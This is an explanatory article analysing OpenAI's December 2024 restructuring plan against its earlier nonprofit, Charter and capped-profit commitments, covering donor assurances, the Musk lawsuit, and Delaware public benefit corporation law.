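# OpenAI's December 2024 conversion plan compared with its 2015 and 2019 promises

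## What OpenAI had promised and what it proposed in December 2024

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. The nonprofit is OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware charity that took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to take money from investors. The subsidiary began as a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, and later became a limited liability company (LLC). It employs most of the staff and sells the products, and the nonprofit's board has controlled it from the start.

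On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit into a public benefit corporation that would run the business itself, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work. Critics, including former employees, objected that OpenAI had promised something else. Whether they were right depends on what the earlier promises said and how far each one committed OpenAI.

OpenAI's promises all concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only a means to that end, and under the Charter, OpenAI would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve that goal.

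A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for the benefit of someone else or for a stated purpose. The directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, to its mission and to the public as beneficiaries, and must act with loyalty and care.

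A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a social purpose written into its founding certificate. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, as O'Brien and Beaty (2025) noted in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. Two of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, had already chosen it.

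### Four documents

Brockman, then chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, launched the laboratory on 11 December 2015 with a post on its website, *Introducing OpenAI*. They wrote for the general public and for researchers they hoped to recruit, and named the donors who had together committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2015) said it aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and would share any patents with the world. The copy now on OpenAI's website, which differs slightly from the original, says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", where the press release that Conn (2015) reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced* has "as is possible safely".

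The Charter is unsigned and undated. Timelines Wiki, a volunteer chronology, dates its release to 9 April 2018, which fits a news report from the next day, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). Much of the Charter concerns how OpenAI would behave towards other AI laboratories and policy institutions, which were its natural readers. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

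OpenAI wanted billions of dollars, and on 11 March 2019 Brockman and Sutskever announced the for-profit in a post titled *OpenAI LP*. OpenAI (2019) promised to put the mission ahead of investors' returns and to keep the new company under the control of the nonprofit's board. Under its "capped-profit" arrangement, investors and employees could earn only up to a limit, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit.

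On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* under the company's name alone, as a public argument written with investors much in mind. In *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, Fortune reporter Kali Hays (2024) counted as many mentions of capital and investors in the post as of AGI. OpenAI (2024) argued that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It promised to continue to have both a nonprofit and a for-profit, with the for-profit's success paying for a stronger nonprofit.

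### The plan and its gaps

OpenAI called its proposals "our plan" but suggested that the decision was not quite final, saying that its board "is evaluating our corporate structure". The existing for-profit would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares of stock and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the for-profit for shares in the PBC, at a fair valuation that independent financial advisers would determine. OpenAI did not say what percentage of the PBC the nonprofit would own, but it predicted "one of the best resourced non-profits in history".

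Under the December 2024 plan, the public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire a leadership team and staff for charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that this would benefit both sides, because the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission and did not easily let the nonprofit do more than control the for-profit.

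In the post, OpenAI mentioned nonprofit control and the cap on returns only when describing its existing structure. It did not say that the nonprofit would give up control or that the cap would be removed, and it did not mention the Charter.

The phrase "run and control" does not quite settle whether the nonprofit would lose control, because a subsidiary can run its own business while a parent body picks its directors. Readers at the time took it to mean that the nonprofit would. In Reuters' *OpenAI outlines new for-profit structure in bid to stay ahead* (2024), Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, called the phrase the key to the announcement, and Hays reported that the nonprofit would no longer have a controlling role.

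OpenAI's later conduct supports them. In May 2025 the board's chair, Bret Taylor, announced a "decision for the nonprofit to retain control", which OpenAI (2025) said it had reached after hearing from civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The need for such a decision suggests that the board had previously meant to give up that control. Ten days later, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was accurate by the middle of May. But the petition they were answering dated from 9 April, and in the same letter they wrote that the board had decided "this month" that the nonprofit would remain in control. The question was therefore at least still open when the petitioners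 wrote.

The evidence on the cap was less direct. Ordinary shares normally carry no ceiling on what their owners can earn, and Reuters had reported in October 2024 that OpenAI's latest funding round, $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, depended on its changing its structure and removing the cap within two years. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general signed by legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former employees, still marked the cap's survival under the plan only as "Rumored no" in its table of safeguards that April. It listed both the commitment to a board with an independent majority and the Charter's promise to stop competing and assist as "Unknown". Altman settled the question of the cap in May 2025, in a letter to employees that OpenAI published with the revised plan. He wrote that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure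 where everyone has stock".

### Aims, commitments, forecasts and binding terms

These documents contain different kinds of promises. "To build value for everyone rather than shareholders" is an aim. It doesn't specify a method, so OpenAI could take on shareholders and still argue that the value was reaching everyone. It made roughly that argument in the December 2024 post, where it wrote of the mission's rewording that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". A single act seldom proves that an organisation has abandoned an aim, so critics have to argue from its conduct over years.

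In 2019, OpenAI committed to a particular arrangement, control by the nonprofit's board. An outsider can check whether the nonprofit still has the power to choose and dismiss the people who run the company, and if it loses that power, the loss has a definite date. OpenAI would then have to argue that circumstances had changed or that it had reserved the right to change course. It did reserve something of the kind in the post describing the arrangement, where it wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". How far that reservation extends is debatable. It directly follows the statement that the mission comes first even with respect to OpenAI's structure, so the natural reading is that OpenAI could change the arrangement to serve the mission, but not just for convenience or because investors demanded it.

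The 2019 post also contains a forecast. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI wrote that "we expect this multiple to be lower for future rounds". If later multiples had gone up instead, OpenAI would have been wrong, but it would have betrayed people's trust only if it hadn't believed the forecast when it made it, or if it had let people keep relying on the forecast after it knew it was wrong.

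A legally binding term is different because a court can act on it. The University of Toledo's *Contracts in U.S. Common Law* reproduces the standard American definition of a contract as a promise for the breach of which "the law gives a remedy". The April 2023 company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a company in the OpenAI group in which people who worked for OpenAI held interests, has a binding term on its cover page. The members agreed that the company's duty to the mission and to the principles of the Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

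Binding terms also have limits. A contract gives rights mainly to the people who sign it, and the public had not signed this one. The clause largely protects the company, because a member who has accepted that the company may never make a profit has a weak basis for suing when it puts the mission first. The parties can also rewrite the contract, and the Aestas agreement was an "amended and restated" version of an earlier one. As Not for Private Gain pointed out in a follow-up to the open letter, OpenAI had created the for-profit's duty to put the mission first by contract, in the LLC's operating agreement. Under the December 2024 plan, a new corporation would need new documents, and the duty would survive only if someone wrote it into them.

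A statement can use legal terms without being legally binding. The OpenAI Charter's line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" was a declaration of principle on a web page, and humanity cannot sue to enforce it. It gained some legal force in 2019, when investors and employees signed agreements that the for-profit's obligation to the Charter came before their own financial stake. A public statement might also gain legal force through charity law if donors gave money because of it. Musk argued along those lines in a lawsuit against OpenAI, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure.

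### From the plan to the restructuring

- 27 December 2024: OpenAI publishes the plan for a PBC that would run and control the business.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI revises it. The for-profit will still become a PBC and ordinary stock will still replace the capped-profit structure, but the nonprofit will keep control.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completes the restructuring. The nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit becomes OpenAI Group PBC.

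The December 2024 plan never took effect. The 2019 structure was still in place, under the nonprofit's board, when OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California in May 2025. The revised plan replaced that structure in October, after nearly a year of dialogue with the two attorneys general, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, distinguished between the two plans in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025), where he spoke of investigating an "initial plan to restructure, followed by its revised plan to recapitalize".

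Under the structure that did take effect, described on OpenAI's *Our structure* page, the Foundation appoints every director of the PBC and can replace them at any time. At closing, it held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, compared with roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. All of them own the same type of stock. The profit cap ended, as readers of the December post had expected, but the nonprofit kept the control they had expected it to lose.

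## The 2015 nonprofit promise and what donors were told

Before the December 2024 plan, OpenAI had already moved away from much of what it said at its launch. In 2015 it described its research as free from financial obligations. That freedom ended in 2019, the year it also agreed to keep a model closed for commercial reasons. The 2024 plan mainly put at risk what remained of the aim to build value for everyone rather than shareholders.

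### The launch undertakings

In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It offered this as a reason to trust the laboratory but did not say how long the arrangement would last. The arrangement ended in March 2019, when OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. Four months later, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, partly in exchange for rights to up to $20 billion of the profits, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers stressed in their May 2025 letter to California's attorney general that OpenAI had told investors it was "under no obligation" to make a profit. This protected the research legally, but OpenAI went back to Microsoft for $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, and because it kept needing new investment,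 it had to care whether investors expected a return.

The aim of building value "for everyone rather than shareholders" lasted longer. Under the 2019 structure, returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, so OpenAI could still point to a mechanism that served the aim. The 2024 plan would remove that mechanism by introducing ordinary shares. The nonprofit would be one shareholder among several, and the public would benefit from the company's growth only through the nonprofit's stake or the company's products.

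OpenAI made a modest commitment on publication, saying it would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code. Many readers thought it had promised more. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported on launch day that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. OpenAI set a clearer standard in an early mission page, which dates from when it had a staff of 60 and which the funder Open Philanthropy kept in its files. It wrote that "we will not keep information private for private benefit", though it expected in the long term to keep some technologies private over safety concerns.

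OpenAI fell short of that standard in July 2019. Its agreement with Microsoft included an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one model, and OpenAI could not open-source the model during that year. This restriction was commercial, so the safety exception does not cover it. When OpenAI licensed its GPT-3 language model exclusively to Microsoft in 2020, Musk said publicly that this seemed like "the opposite of open".

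Any break with the patent promise is harder to date. OpenAI said it would share its patents, "if any". After creating the for-profit, it moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit, and all the employees, into the new company. Any sharing then depended on a company with investors. That weakened the promise, but the transfer doesn't show that OpenAI refused anyone the use of a patent.

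OpenAI's current copy of the launch post no longer includes the word "safely" in its sentence on wide distribution. The word appeared in the press release that Conn reproduced, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, published the same week, also quotes it from OpenAI's website. The omission works against OpenAI because it makes the promise look more absolute than it was. The original wording lets OpenAI argue that it had qualified its commitment to wide distribution from the first day.

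### What OpenAI told the authorities

OpenAI made firmer statements in its legal filings. It filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before the launch, and attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry. The certificate describes a corporation "not organized for the private gain of any person", whose property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its stated purposes. None of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If the corporation dissolves, whatever is left after paying its debts must go to another charity or to government.

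The certificate's language on openness is much looser: OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". A court would have trouble finding a breach of that sentence, because OpenAI promised only to try, and only in circumstances it didn't specify. The certificate therefore gives critics a stronger argument about private gain than about open source.

OpenAI was more specific in September 2016, when it applied to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for recognition as a charity. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, it told the IRS that it did not intend to help develop "commercial products or equipment" and had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies. It said it would make its research freely available, release software under open-source licences and keep ownership of its intellectual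 property. It called regular sharing with the public "central to the mission". The IRS granted the tax exemption that November.

Most of these were statements of intention, and the tax system allows for changes of plan. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that OpenAI would have to report changes on its annual tax returns, which it has done. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that its mission had stayed constant while its methods had evolved. That is a fair answer on joint ventures and products, but a weaker one on sharing research, which OpenAI had described as part of its mission. OpenAI had dropped the plans about ownership and commercial partners by the end of 2019, well before it proposed a public benefit corporation.

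In April 2020, OpenAI amended the certificate. OpenAI (2025) quoted both versions in an October 2025 court motion. The specific purpose changed from "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" to "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", the wording of the mission. Under the revised sentence about open source, OpenAI would "seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit when applicable. A company can distribute technology by selling access to it, so the new wording, unlike the old, fits a commercial product. The amendment came nine months after the Microsoft licence, when OpenAI had already changed its practice.

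### What donors gave and what Musk heard

OpenAI received far less than the $1 billion its launch donors had committed. In its court motion, which relies on its tax filings, it reported about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020. In the December 2024 post, it put the figure at $137 million.

Estimates of Musk's share vary more. Gonzalez Rogers treated donations of more than $44 million as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), and Fortune (2025) reported around $45 million. By January 2026, after both sides had exchanged evidence, her figure was about $38 million, a little over a quarter of the total. It included quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020.

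In 2017 the founders concluded that donations would not pay for AGI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to prefer adding a for-profit affiliate, while Musk wanted OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". On 20 September Musk lost patience and wrote to the others: "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would not fund OpenAI further without a firm commitment, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding" for a start-up. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman said he also wanted to continue with it, in a message passed on by Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later joined OpenAI's board. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

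Brockman's private files show that he had doubts about what he was telling Musk. That September he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After talking with Sutskever on 6 November, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose. He also wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He thought converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

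These notes are good evidence that at least one founder wanted a for-profit while Musk was being told that the nonprofit would continue. They are weaker evidence of a settled plan to deceive him, because Brockman was arguing with himself about what he could honestly say, and the for-profit came 16 months later, not three. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the September messages were at most "expressions of present feeling" and so could not amount to fraud. That argument fits Altman's word "enthusiastic" better than the exchange as a whole, since Musk had just asked for a firm commitment and said his money depended on it.

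Some of the evidence also weakens Musk's position. His Tesla proposal would have tied OpenAI to a public company with shareholders, although he insisted throughout the discussions that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion offer for all of OpenAI's assets, which OpenAI presented as inconsistent with his claim that they had to stay where they were. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers noted evidence implying that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. If Musk was willing to see OpenAI become a business under his own control, his objection looks less principled, but that would not mean the other founders were free to tell him something untrue.

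Musk gave most of the money before he received the 2017 assurances, relying on what OpenAI said in 2015 and 2016, so the assurances can explain only part of his giving. According to OpenAI, he had stopped his quarterly payments in August 2017, a month before he received them. Afterwards he paid mainly rent, including just under $10 million after he left the board in February 2018.

Like Musk, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, thought donors had paid for something else. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

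### The charitable trust argument

A charitable trust is property that its holder is legally required to use for a particular charitable purpose. Under California law, the giver must have shown an intention to create the trust, the trust must have property, and its purpose must be charitable. Musk argued that his gifts met these requirements and that OpenAI broke the trust by becoming, in effect, a closed-source for-profit.

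Musk's argument begins with what the founders said when they asked for money. In June 2015 Altman sent him a plan for a nonprofit whose technology would be used "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In March 2016 Brockman described OpenAI's altruistic aims to him, and Musk answered, "Sounds good." Together with the launch post and the certificate of incorporation, these emails make it fairly clear that OpenAI sought the gifts for a stated purpose.

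Musk must then show that the purpose legally restricted how OpenAI could use his donations, and his evidence for this is weaker. No contract or gift document set out terms. A donor can share a charity's aims, and even give because of them, without imposing a legal condition on the gift. In Musk's favour, California courts tend to read a gift as a trust rather than a conditional gift, and OpenAI had declared its property irrevocably dedicated to its purposes.

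The last premise is that conversion would divert the assets from that purpose. Musk could point to the intellectual property and staff that left the nonprofit after March 2019, and to a 2024 proposal for a company with ordinary shareholders to run the business. Altman had already shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, and one objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control".

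OpenAI answered that the gifts were unrestricted. Its bylaws of January 2016, in force while Musk was a director, gave it "complete control and discretion" over contributions unless the board decided otherwise in a particular case. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and Musk had access to them but did not object. OpenAI argued that the only limits his lawyers could name were those in its certificate, its Charter and other public documents, which apply to every donor's gift.

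In the same motion, however, OpenAI cited a California case holding that a charity's declared purposes place all its assets under a charitable trust. If so, the 2015 certificate bound OpenAI, and the dispute was over whether one donor could enforce it or only a public official such as the attorney general. Even if Musk could not enforce the certificate, OpenAI could still owe the public what it required.

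OpenAI also argued that Musk had not given it the cash. He first paid YC.org, a fiscal sponsor, meaning an existing charity that collects tax-deductible gifts for a project still waiting for its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately, gives up ownership of the money and can only advise where it should go. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money before OpenAI received it. This is a serious argument about ownership, but it has little bearing on what OpenAI had promised, since neither side identified a case in which an intermediary failed to pass on the money as directed.

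OpenAI's lawyers responded to the claim of diversion in the May 2025 letter, which replied to a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. They left the courts to decide whether a trust existed, but argued that OpenAI had diverted nothing either way. They wrote that when the nonprofit transferred assets to the for-profit in 2019, it received a capped stake worth the assets' fair market value, according to an independent valuation, plus its right to the surplus. They added that gains for employees and investors were a normal result of raising money for the mission, and compared the structure to that of the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that owns the company behind the Firefox browser.

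A fair price answers the charge that someone took the charity's wealth, but only partly answers the charge that OpenAI changed what the wealth was for. Donors in 2016 were paying for a laboratory that would do research and share it. A stake in a company can fund good works, but even an accurately valued stake is not that laboratory. The December 2024 plan would have raised the same problem, because the nonprofit would again have exchanged its interest for shares at a fair valuation. The Mozilla comparison also depends on the parent keeping control of its subsidiary, which OpenAI's board had only decided to do that month.

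OpenAI's remaining defence was that Musk had known about the for-profit for years. Altman sent him draft terms for it in August 2018 and a draft announcement on 6 March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. When the news came out five days later, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the specifics of the profit cap or informed him that substantially all of the assets had left the nonprofit. Musk pointed to the 2023 Microsoft deal, which he said had removed the cap.

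### Musk v. Altman

Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, before OpenAI published its plan, and later asked the court to block any conversion while the case went on. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. She found the emails "highly suggestive" but called Musk's likelihood of winning "a toss-up", which was not enough for an emergency order. She also wrote that if a trust existed, preventing a breach would serve the public interest, and that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes irreparable harm. She offered an early trial on that claim. The ruling was the court's most direct comment on the December 2024 plan, but it did not decide whether the plan was legal.

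In April 2025 California's attorney general declined to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, so he had to rely on his own standing as a donor. In October he dropped his remaining contract claim, and OpenAI asked the judge to decide the rest without a trial. She refused on 15 January 2026 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI bid to block trial on Musk's fraud claims denied*).

Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning depended partly on who may enforce a charitable trust. Until 1964 only the attorney general could do so in California. The state's supreme court then extended the right to people with a "sufficient special interest", and in 2005 an appeal court let a donor who had endowed a surgery professorship sue the foundation that held the gift. OpenAI objected that this donor's contract sent the gift elsewhere if the university broke the terms, whereas Musk had kept no such right. She held that Musk could sue. She also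 relied on a standard modern restatement of trust law that gives the person who creates a trust the right to enforce it. OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" and part of a "pattern of harassment", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

By the time the trial opened in late April, Musk had narrowed his case to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as Fortune (2026) reported. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and unanimously found on 18 May that he had sued too late.

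The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the jury answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit, which Fortune gave as three years. So neither the judge nor the jury decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, or whether OpenAI had broken one.

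The finding still has some bearing on when OpenAI departed from its 2015 promises. Musk sued in August 2024 under a three-year limit, so the finding means he had reason to act before August 2021. OpenAI denies that it broke any promise, but to win on timing it argued that the change Musk complained of was visible by 2019. That fits the history of the promises made at launch and makes it harder to treat the December 2024 plan as the point when OpenAI stopped being the organisation its first donors had funded.

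Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His prospects look poor. Appeal courts seldom reopen findings of fact, and DW (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding in this case. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said a litigant can appeal such a ruling only in very rare circumstances, "because it's usually a clear rule".

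## Putting the mission before investors under nonprofit control

Unlike much of what OpenAI said at its launch, its 2019 promise to put the mission ahead of investors' returns was still in force in December 2024, in contracts as well as on its website. The plan it published that month would have required the company's directors to balance the mission against those returns.

### How the 2019 structure put the mission first

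OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran the business as general partner, and the investors and employees shared in the profits as limited partners. By 2023 the nonprofit held the same power through a wholly owned manager company, as Not for Private Gain (2025) explained in its May follow-up letter. The nonprofit's board could therefore make business decisions directly, without going through another company's directors.

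OpenAI gave the partnership a "primary fiduciary obligation" to advance the aims of the Charter. Investors and employees accepted in their agreements that this obligation came before their own financial stakes, and the agreements opened with a warning in a large purple box. An investor who lost everything because the board had put safety first would have had little basis for a legal claim.

OpenAI also tried to limit directors' conflicts of interest by allowing only a minority of them to hold stakes in the partnership. Only directors without stakes could vote when the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including on any payouts. In March 2019, three of the eight directors were employees. The other five included Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was one of the first investors. OpenAI did not say in the post whether a stake held through a foundation counted.

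Because a charity ran the business, public officials had some power over it too. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 1991 that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals". The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce that duty, as Not for Private Gain stressed in its April 2025 letter to them, so they could challenge the nonprofit board's decisions about the for-profit.

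Altman cited these arrangements to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its long-term mission, and he listed the nonprofit's full control, the directors' duty to the mission, the board's independent majority and the profit caps. He wrote that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors" and that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Although the testimony was not a contract, it is strong evidence that OpenAI regarded these rules as safeguards and wanted others to rely on them, because Altman was explaining to lawmakers why a company with billions of dollars from Microsoft would still serve the public.

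Six months later the board used its legal power to remove Altman as chief executive, but it could not make the dismissal last. It reinstated him the same month, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees had backed him. The petitioners who wrote to California in April 2025 attributed that support to the employees' financial stakes. OpenAI's lawyers said there was "zero support" for that claim.

The Charter's promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safer project that was close to AGI would have been a harder test of whether OpenAI put its mission before investors, because keeping it could wipe out the for-profit's value. OpenAI warned investors in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values even if their payouts fell to zero. But an outsider would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken the promise, because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is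 "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and the Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements".

### What a public benefit corporation has to balance

The Delaware Code does not rank the three interests that a PBC's directors must balance. Directors satisfy their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would ...". Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, a director with a financial stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

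Members of the public cannot sue, because a PBC's directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing rule. At the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, that stake would have been worth about $3.1 billion. If the company lists on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to report to the public unless its own rules require it.

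In May 2025 Not for Private Gain called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice", noting no reported case of shareholders enforcing one. Delaware's Court of Chancery gave some guidance in a July 2026 decision about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower was short of cash and accepted a rescue loan that let two lenders raise their ownership from about 25% to about 85% at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in its previous funding round. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal.

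Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must try to get the best price reasonably available. The court held that this rule cannot apply to a PBC, whose directors have other interests to weigh, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). It dismissed the suit because the shareholders had challenged only the search for a better price and had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the borrowers or the public benefit.

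The decision helps both sides of the argument about OpenAI. It makes it less likely that investors could force a PBC's directors to put profit first by suing them, which the Not for Private Gain signatories had feared. But it equally protects directors who consider the mission and then put profit first.

The signatories also wrote that only shareholders with strong financial reasons to favour returns would be able to sue. They overlooked the nonprofit, which would also have been a shareholder, almost certainly with more than the 2% needed to sue. The attorneys general could have pressed it to do so. But it could only have asked a court to make the directors balance the mission with other interests, including shareholders' returns, and the directors would have had the statute's protection. The nonprofit could also have voted its shares, but as a minority shareholder it could have been outvoted.

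### A profitable model that is unsafe to release

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that would earn billions of dollars, and its safety staff conclude that releasing it would be dangerous.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The nonprofit's board, or executives who answer to it. Directors with stakes cannot vote if investors' interests may conflict with the mission. | The PBC's board, or executives who answer to it. |
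| Under what duty | To advance the mission. Profit matters only as far as it serves the mission. | To balance shareholders' returns, the people affected and the mission. |
| What investors can do | Very little, because they agreed that the mission comes first. | Sue if they own 2% of the shares and think the directors failed to balance. |
| What public officials can do | Enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the mission. | Supervise how the nonprofit uses its rights as a shareholder. |

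A PBC's board could lawfully hold back a dangerous model because it must consider the public benefit and the people affected, as well as shareholders. A shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would probably fail. The two structures differ more when the board wants to release the model. In 2019, releasing it for the revenue would have breached the directors' duty, and an attorney general could have sued. Under the December 2024 plan, directors who read the safety assessment, weighed it against the revenue and chose to release the model would probably have met their legal duty, unless the danger was so plain that no sensible person would have agreed.

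### The critics' case against the plan

The April 2025 letter sets out the fullest version of the critics' case. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and building AGI is only a means to that.
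2. In the race to build AGI, investors' interests will sometimes diverge from humanity's.
3. Nonprofit control, under a duty that the attorneys general can enforce, makes OpenAI put humanity first when that happens.
4. The plan would remove that control, and no payment to the nonprofit could buy the same influence over AGI.
5. The plan therefore threatens the purpose, and the nonprofit's directors have no legal power to approve it.

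Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Brockman said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI", and the rules on directors' stakes make sense only if OpenAI expected conflicts with investors. In a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, a group of former employees called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard" and said it had helped OpenAI attract and keep talent. OpenAI's lawyers quoted the brief with approval a month later while defending that structure to California's attorney general.

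The signatories objected to the nonprofit giving up control for money, comparing the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. Two people who had left OpenAI during 2024 made similar objections on X when the plan came out. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the safety of very advanced AI, was disappointed that the mission had shrunk to charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Miles Brundage, a former senior policy adviser, wrote that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the company was no substitute for a company whose own decisions, on pricing as well as safety, followed the mission.

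OpenAI's best answer is that falling behind would also harm the mission. Its lawyers warned that companies with no charitable purpose could end up with AGI, and the Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective. That is a reasonable argument for raising more capital, but a much weaker one for ending nonprofit control. The signatories complained that OpenAI had never explained why investors' wish for simpler shares required ending that control. The outcome supported their complaint, because in October 2025 OpenAI adopted ordinary shares and left the nonprofit in control. The claim that the directors had no power to approve the plan is less certain, because OpenAI withdrew the plan before any court had ruled on the question.

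### Did OpenAI reserve the right to balance?

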